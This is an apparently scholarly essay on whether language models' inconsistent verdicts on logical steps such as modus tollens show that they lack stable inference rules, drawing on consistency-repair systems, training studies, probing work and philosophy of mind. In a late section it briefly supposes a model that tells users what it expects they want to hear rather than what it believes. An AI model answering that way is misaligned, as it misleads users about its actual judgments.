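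Unlike REFLEX's check, this one includes a formal version of the premises, so even a single wrong answer can fail it. A solver given the same formulas could also work out the answers without the model.

The check can also miss broken chains because an "unknown" answer adds nothing to it. Suppose a model says that the premises entail "Alex and Chris finished" but leave "Chris finished" unknown. These answers break the chaining requirement but pass the check because they don't rule out that Chris finished. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed at 16 to 19 percent, so models didn't become consistent just by giving that answer more often.

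### Training the model instead

Unlike a solver, training changes the model itself. In 2019, Li and colleagues trained models with penalties for breaking the rules of symmetry and chaining.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tried to make models more consistent without giving them any rules. They trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that describes the order of 200 items. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each model's training texts. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with one another.

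Betz and Richardson measured a model's beliefs by hiding the relation between two items and recording the probability the model gave to each way of filling the gap. They counted a chaining violation if the model's belief in a conclusion was lower than the product of its beliefs in the two premises. For example, a model that believes each premise to degree 0.9 must believe the conclusion to at least degree 0.81. Some models violated more than 15 percent of these constraints.

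*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* suggests that models can be inconsistent because they combine different authors' views one sentence at a time, much as a vote would. Suppose three authors put three items in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that follows the majority on each sentence ends up with a circular order, even though each author was consistent.

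Betz and Richardson then had the models train on their own output. In each of 300 rounds, a model wrote texts starting from its strongest beliefs, and a program kept sentences from the texts that the model rated most probable. The model then trained on these sentences, mixed with some of the original material. Chaining violations became less frequent.

The measure closest to judging a step is how strongly a model believes a conclusion when given premises that entail it. This belief should be 1, but on average the models did not improve on this measure. Their belief fell short mainly when they had strongly disbelieved the conclusion beforehand, which looks a lot like belief bias. Betz and Richardson argue that these cases may not be failures. If a conclusion has probability zero, so does any set of premises that entails it, and the usual rules of probability don't define a degree of belief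 given impossible premises. This is a fair defense of the models' degrees of belief, but it wouldn't excuse a wrong verdict on validity, because judging a step means supposing that its premises are true.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a version of Macaw trained on ordinary language with a penalty for breaking logical rules. The training made the model more consistent and more accurate about facts, and it outperformed a version repaired with a solver-based method called ConCoRD. Ordinary training on facts worked badly, because about 90 percent of the statements were false and the model learned to call almost everything false. Such a model would rarely break a rule like REFLEX's, because it would rarely judge the premises true.

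Repair can also produce training data for the model. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) has a model write statements that follow from a starting text or contradict it, then trains the model on the most probable consistent subset. Kassner and colleagues had suggested something similar as a next step for REFLEX.

Most of this work trains models on the truth of statements rather than the validity of steps, and the benefits may not carry over to judging steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others.

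Training may also change only how a model answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models that gave wrong answers about negated statements, such as ones about geography. Simple formulas could already extract the correct answers from the models' internal states. Fine-tuning on example answers corrected the models' answers, while the formulas remained as accurate as before. If the same holds for judging whether a step is valid, training could fix inconsistent verdicts that come from misreading a "not", but it would help less where the model never computed what follows.

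### Is it the model that is consistent, or the system?

Betz and Richardson object to drawing conclusions about models from systems like REFLEX. The designers add constraints that make the system rational, so its success isn't evidence for or against the model's own ability to reason. In the ice example, REFLEX's explanation is that heating melts ice and melting leaves a puddle. That can't be the reason for the model's own answer, which was the opposite. And since REFLEX never changes the model, the model would give the same answer if asked again.

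Kassner and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the explanation as faithful to the overall system but say they make no claim about the model's internal reasoning. That may be enough for someone who uses the system, because REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph. A user who finds a false premise there has found something that could have affected the answer.

The graph before the repair reveals more about the model, because it records the model's verdicts along with their conflicts. Even that graph may depend on how REFLEX's questions are worded. Kassner and colleagues mention a stricter definition of belief, which would also require the model to answer "yes" to a statement's paraphrases and implications, but they use the simpler one.

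Training avoids the objection only if the model stays consistent without a solver, on steps and wordings it didn't see in training. Betz and Richardson's models had no solver, but their whole language consisted of two relations, "before" and "after", which are simple enough to reason about without a language model.

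## Does inconsistency show that the model has no stable inference rules?

Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has no stable inference rules. It can show that the model doesn't always apply a particular rule. But the model might always follow a different rule, or follow the right one except when something interferes, and it takes other evidence to find out which.

An inference rule is a general pattern, such as modus tollens, that licenses particular steps. The argument that models lack such rules goes like this:

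1. Having an inference rule means accepting all its instances, however someone words them.
2. Models accept some instances of modus tollens and reject others that differ only in wording.
3. So models don't have modus tollens as a rule.

The argument is valid because it has the form of modus tollens, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The premise about models' verdicts is true of some models and nearly false of others. GPT-5.4-mini often changed its answer when Gu and Chen contraposed a premise, but o4-mini rarely did. GPT-5.4 was far more consistent on Jiang and Zhai's reworded problems when it reasoned at length.

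The premise about what it takes to have a rule is more doubtful. Taken literally, it implies that people have no inference rules either, since they are more likely to accept a step when they believe its conclusion. A more reasonable premise would require a model to accept most instances of the rule, or to accept them under good conditions, but philosophers disagree about the details.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that models lack modus tollens. Showing that they have no stable rules at all would also require ruling out the other rules they might be following.

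### Three rules and four versions of a step

Here are three rules that a judge could use:

- Follow modus tollens, and accept nothing that merely looks like it.
- Accept whatever has the surface form of modus tollens: an "if… then" sentence, then its "then" part with "not" or "it is not the case that" added, then its "if" part with "not" added.
- Accept any step whose conclusion is plausible.

The table shows what each rule predicts for four versions of a step. The conclusion is that Alex did not finish the marathon in an hour, which is plausible because nobody runs that fast. In the nonsense version, the conclusion is that Alex did not blick the marathon.

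| Version | Premises | Modus tollens | Surface form | Plausible conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | If Alex finished the marathon in an hour, then Alex took a shortcut. Alex did not take a shortcut. | accept | accept | accept |
| Nonsense words | If Alex blicked the marathon, then Alex daxed. Alex did not dax. | accept | accept | no prediction |
| "Not must" | If Alex finished the marathon in an hour, then Alex must have taken a shortcut. It is not the case that Alex must have taken a shortcut. | reject | accept | accept |
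| "Might not" | If Alex finished the marathon in an hour, then Alex must have taken a shortcut. Alex might not have taken a shortcut. | reject | reject | accept |

The last two versions look like modus tollens but are invalid on the most natural reading. Suppose we don't know how long Alex took. Anyone who finished in an hour must have taken a shortcut, but nothing we know shows that Alex took one. So it is not the case that Alex must have taken a shortcut, and Alex might not have. Both premises are acceptable, but for all we know Alex did take a shortcut and finished in an hour.

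A logician could instead read the conditional to mean that finishing in an hour guarantees that the whole clause "Alex must have taken a shortcut" is true. Both versions are then valid. On either reading, the two versions should get the same verdict, because "it is not the case that Alex must have" and "Alex might not have" mean the same thing.

The surface-form judge contradicts itself by accepting one and rejecting the other, even though it follows a fixed rule exactly. Holliday and colleagues found that models gave logically inconsistent verdicts on steps with "must" and "might", and a rule of this kind could produce such verdicts.

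Contradictory verdicts can be evidence that a model follows a rule. Suppose a model accepts the first three versions and rejects the "might not" version. Suppose also that each judge departs from its rule at random 10 percent of the time, and that the plausibility judge guesses when a version contains nonsense words. The surface-form judge would give these four verdicts with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The modus tollens judge would have to depart from its rule on the "not must" version, which gives a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07. For the plausibility judge, the probability is 0.9² × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04. The verdicts are therefore nine times as likely under the surface-form rule as under modus tollens.

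Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly in the study by Hasan and colleagues. It got most questions with "not correct" or "not valid" wrong, but its answers fit a simple pattern. They made sense as answers to the same questions without the "not".

Four verdicts aren't enough to show which rule a judge follows, since a judge that accepts everything except sentences containing "might" would give the same four. An invalid step without "might" would distinguish that judge from one that goes by surface form. A tester could detect a judge that goes by plausibility by using a valid step with an absurd conclusion: if Paris is in France, then Rome is in Spain; Rome is not in Spain; so Paris is not in France.

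### How much coherence does it take to have a rule?

According to interpretationism, a philosophical view whose best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, someone has a belief if attributing it to them makes the best sense of their behavior. Davidson and Dennett wrote about beliefs, but the idea extends to inference rules. On this view, a model has modus tollens if attributing the rule to it makes the best sense of its verdicts. The verdicts must be somewhat coherent, because verdicts without any pattern would fit every rule equally badly, but they don't have to be perfectly coherent.

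*Gullible Yet Intelligible* (O'Brien, 2006) sets out three conditions under which Davidson accepted that a person can hold contradictory beliefs. Most of the person's beliefs must be consistent, they must not be aware of both contradictory beliefs at once, and they must be able to recover when the contradiction comes to light.

Many models arguably meet these conditions. Most of their verdicts agree. If a tester asks each question in a separate conversation, the model never has both conflicting answers in its context. Models can also revise their answers when someone points out a conflict, as they did when Salla and colleagues used a solver to find the conflicts. But these revisions don't outlast the conversation. The model itself hasn't changed, so it may well make the same mistake in the next one. Davidson presumably didn't have in mind someone who keeps correcting a mistake and then making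 it again.

Dennett is stricter about contradictions. On his view, as O'Brien reports it, talk of beliefs stops making sense when someone is irrational, and we have to explain the mistake at a lower level, such as how the system works. This fits some of the findings about negation. If a model's internal state still contains the right judgment but the model processes the "not" in the question incorrectly, we can explain the judgment by a rule and the mistake by how the model processes the question.

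O'Brien thinks that even Davidson asks for too much consistency. He imagines a community called Gullible, whose citizens feel morally obliged to believe whatever anyone tells them. They believe that the world is round, from their own investigations, and also that it is flat, because mischievous tourists told them so. They argue passionately that meat is murder, then eat steak tartare with the tourists. O'Brien argues that we can still understand these people, because we know how they acquired their beliefs and can see how each belief affects their actions.

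O'Brien is less sure about a second imaginary community, whose water contains a drug that affects reasoning. When its members believe p and that p entails q, they conclude that q is false. He doubts that he could imagine thinking that way. So a person who holds many contradictory beliefs may still be intelligible, while someone who systematically reverses modus ponens may not be. Recent models are much closer to the citizens of Gullible, since they usually get plain modus ponens right.

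Comparing models with people also helps avoid a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. The paper gives the example of expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing human errors as slips. This concern is a good reason to reject any standard for having a rule that people would fail. But it doesn't show that models meet the right standard, and two judges with the same error rate can use very different rules.

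### Is there any reason for a model to be consistent?

Davidson's approach assumes that a speaker is trying to get things right. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether this holds for language models. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of the norms of rationality, while those norms don't apply to something arational, such as a toaster.

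Developers first train a language model to predict text, and much of that text contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only this training has no reason to be consistent, because a good model of inconsistent text should reproduce the inconsistency. Its internal states succeed if they help to predict the next word, whether or not they are true. They therefore aren't beliefs, because any false belief is defective. If developers then train the model to be truthful, its internal states are also meant to be true. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the model ought to avoid them.

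Chatbots' contradictions are hard to interpret because chatbots have been through both kinds of training. A contradiction might mean that the model failed to be rational or that it succeeded in modeling inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to train models on artificial text whose consistency they control. Betz and Richardson's small models come close to this, but their simulated authors disagreed with one another, so the text as a whole was still inconsistent.

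Disagreement in the training data probably explains inconsistency about facts better than inconsistency about inference steps. Authors who disagree about who won a race usually agree about what would follow if Chris had lost. But the training data also contains many fallacies, and nobody seems to have measured how often its authors disagree about which inferences are valid.

Whether a model ought to be consistent is a separate question from whether it has a rule. A pocket calculator, for example, applies the rules of addition but has no obligation to be rational.

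### When something masks the rule

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped, because the foam only masks its fragility. If having a rule is also a disposition, to accept the rule's instances, then something might mask it too, and a model could have the rule but still reject some of its instances.

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that one test result can't establish whether a system has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect models of performing well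 without competence, like a student who cheats, but rarely consider that a model may be competent and still perform badly, like a nervous student.

They describe three kinds of factor that can hide a model's competence, and each has a counterpart in the tests of reasoning steps.

A model may judge reasoning steps inconsistently because the task also demands a skill unrelated to inference. Models often did worse when researchers asked them which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" was the better sentence than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Explaining or reporting a judgment about grammar is a different skill from being sensitive to grammar. Similarly, a model may be able to infer what follows from the premises but answer incorrectly when asked "does it not follow that…?"

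The model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds the model preferred "jars", but after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". GPT-5.4 becomes less inconsistent when it reasons at length, which looks like the same effect.

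Finally, a model may have a stable inference rule that another process interferes with. Researchers found that a small model trained on modular arithmetic (the kind that clocks use) had developed a general method while its memorized answers were still causing errors. Belief bias could work the same way. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite evidence that models form a general circuit for syllogisms and that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it.

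One could excuse any failure this way. A model that accepted valid and invalid steps equally often might still "have" modus tollens, with something masking it every time. Millière and Rathkopf therefore look at the cause of the failure. They treat a failure as external to the competence if its cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds, but a failure in the parts that normally produce the right answer can't be excused this way.

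A tester who can't look inside the model can remove whatever may be hiding its stable inference rules and see whether its verdicts on the same steps improve. This test supports limited computation as an explanation of GPT-5.4's errors on reworded problems about people in a line, but not of its errors on the quantifier questions in Gu and Chen's benchmark, where it contradicted itself more when it reasoned more.

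It can still be unclear whether a cause of error is external to the inference rule. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles, such as continuing a pattern from ABC to MNO, when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Negation raises the same problem for modus tollens. Misreading a "not" in the tester's question seems external to the rule, but a model that misreads a "not" in a premise is having trouble with the rule itself, because modus tollens is partly a rule about "not".

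### Looking for the rule inside the model

Another approach is to look for an internal state that functions as a rule. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when a model's internal state counts as a belief. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to a state that represents whether a step is valid.

| Criterion | For a belief | For a judgment of validity |
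|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer | It matches the correct verdict on clear cases |
| Coherence | It survives rewording and reverses under negation | It survives equivalent rewording and respects negation and chaining |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for any subject | Researchers can read it in the same way for any subject and type of step |
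| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it changes the verdict |

All four criteria can be met to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models, and point out that people don't have it either. Other things being equal, the more coherent a state is, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief. On this account, an inconsistency lowers the score on one criterion, but doesn't show that the model has no belief or rule.

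The criteria are useful together because each is easy to satisfy alone. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined a method that uses a model's internal states to tell whether the model takes a statement to be true. The method was more than 80 percent accurate on plain statements but only 40 to 60 percent accurate on negated ones, so it was probably detecting something that merely accompanies truth in simple sentences. Coherence doesn't prove that a state represents truth either, because a coherent-looking state could instead represent a property such as "true and easy to verify" or "believed by most Westerners."

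The validity direction that Bertolazzi and colleagues found meets the criterion of use very well, since steering along it reversed nearly every verdict. But it overlaps with the direction for truth, so it may not represent validity alone. The formula that Jang and colleagues corrected meets the coherence criterion fairly well, because it still worked when they negated the question. Neither study tested enough kinds of steps to show much about uniformity.

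On a stricter account, whether a model has an inference rule depends on how it gets from premises to conclusion. Millière and Buckner explain the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular content and computations that don't. Completing "curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, whereas modus ponens works the same way whatever the premises are about. Millière and Buckner also describe a small model that learned to trace variables through computer programs. It began with shallow shortcuts and ended with a general method that worked for any variable, so this kind of neural network can learn a rule in the strict sense.

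Inconsistency doesn't always show that a model has no stable inference rules. Another small model, trained on moves from the board game Othello, at first seemed to keep track of the whole board in an orderly way. Later work suggested that it added up the results of many local rules, some of which conflicted. If large models judge reasoning steps like this, their inconsistency would come from having too many rules, and it may be a mistake to ask whether they have a single rule.

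### Why perfect consistency would not be enough

Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued in 1982 that no record of someone's answers, however consistent, can establish which rule they are following. By this argument, even if a model accepted every instance of modus tollens it was ever given, that would not establish that it was following modus tollens. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models.

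Kripke's example is addition. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic objects that the right answer, given what you have always meant by "plus", is 5. Perhaps you meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules, so your past answers can't show that you meant plus.

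Barman and colleagues argue that you can't answer the skeptic by saying you were always disposed to say 125, because the skeptic can then ask how you know that you are disposed to add rather than to "quadd". For a model, the training data corresponds to your past sums. Passing further tests doesn't help, since it only makes the finite record longer.

Departures from a rule outside the tested range occur in practice as well as in philosophers' examples. Even with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 lost its near-perfect consistency on the longest lines of people in Jiang and Zhai's problems, though length may not be the only cause. Its results on the shorter problems gave no reason to expect this.

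Kripke's argument also undermines the claim that an inconsistent model has no rule. Any record of verdicts, however contradictory, fits some rule if we allow rules like "accept these 40 sentences and reject those 60". The claim is meaningful only if we consider just the reasonably simple rules and ask which, if any, predicts the model's next verdicts.

Barman and colleagues suggest testing whether a model has learned a rule by looking at how its accuracy declines as problems get longer. They argue that accuracy should fall gradually if the model has learned the rule, because of limits on memory and precision, but collapse if it has learned only what its training data looked like. In one experiment, they gave ten models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to apply it repeatedly. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 39 percent of 35-digit sums.

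The drop from 90 to 39 percent is close to what random slips would produce. If the model has the same chance of a slip at every digit, 90 percent accuracy over five digits implies 0.9⁷ ≈ 48 percent over 35. With 100 sums at each length, the difference between 48 percent and the observed 39 percent could be chance. Llama 3.1 70B declined faster than this, from 82 percent to zero, when a constant slip rate would have left it at about 25 percent.

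Kripke's solution was that a community decides what counts as following a rule, by correcting people who go wrong. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of answers, not a community. This objection seems to overlook that people correct models during training and in conversation. But those corrections are finite too, and the ones made in conversation don't usually change the model itself.

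### Accepting a rule is different from using it

Lewis Carroll made a related point in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept that if these two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, adds this as a third premise, and still refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles then asks him to accept that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on forever.

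The Tortoise accepts every rule that Achilles states but never infers anything, so using a rule must be different from accepting one more statement.

In a modern example, Barman and colleagues put an addition rule in the prompt, and Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right. But it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. In the other 66, it made a mistake in the steps it wrote down or reached the sum in some other way. In another test, the model had to turn a word problem into a formula and then apply that formula to new numbers. Of the 191 problems where its formula was correct, it got 181 right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with a much wider range. Many of these failures may be arithmetic errors, but they show that a model can write down a correct rule and still fail to apply it correctly.

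Carroll's point also limits what consistency tests can show, because the tests ask models to judge whether steps are valid, which is different from taking them. A model might use modus tollens reliably when it solves problems but answer erratically when asked whether an instance of it is valid, much as a fluent speaker may be bad at explaining grammar. It might also judge instances reliably but fail to apply the rule consistently when it solves problems.

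Some philosophers hold that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it. Paul Boghossian, whom Millière and Buckner cite, calls this the "taking condition". If it is right, contradictory judgments about support are serious evidence that a model is not reasoning. But if "taking" just means having another belief, Lewis Carroll's Tortoise can have that belief and still not draw the conclusion. Many philosophers also find the condition too demanding, because it seems to rule out unconscious reasoning and reasoning by animals.

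### Rules that hold only in some contexts

A model may also have a rule that it uses only in some contexts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability under changes of prompt potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires, and they offer two possible replies.

One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent. A chatbot that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is then two agents with different goals, and neither is unstable. In consistency tests, this would mean that a model never contradicts itself across conversations, because a different agent gives each verdict. But this view is much less natural for two wordings of one question than for poetry and chess. It would also make rules useless for prediction, since a rule found in one conversation would give no information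 about the next.

The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers don't always match what it believes. Such a model might say "yes" to "does it not follow that…?" because the question seems to invite it. But this reply also casts doubt on the model's consistent verdicts. If the model says what it expects people to want to hear, it may accept modus tollens for that reason too, and not because it believes the rule is valid.

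Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't settle such questions by looking only at a model's internal states. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with what is at stake. Both can guide behavior and are fairly coherent, so current methods for reading internal states have trouble telling them apart. These methods would also have trouble with fragmented beliefs, where different contexts bring out different beliefs.

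Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from a model's behavior in many settings, varying its training, instructions, prompts, tools and how much of the conversation it can see. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Most consistency tests vary only the prompt. A fuller test might give a model the same step in a logic exercise, a legal document and a debugging task, then raise the stakes without changing the evidence.

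Researchers can explain away failures with context-specific rules as easily as with masks, by inventing a new context for each failure. They can prevent this by specifying the context before testing it on new steps. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that it might apply conditional rules reliably when the premises contain at most one "not". Researchers could write new instances of modus tollens, some within that limit and some beyond it, add invalid steps that look similar, and repeat each prompt to measure the noise. If the model judged nearly all the steps within the limit correctly and did much worse beyond it, the restricted rule would describe it better than either "it has modus tollens" or "it has no rule".
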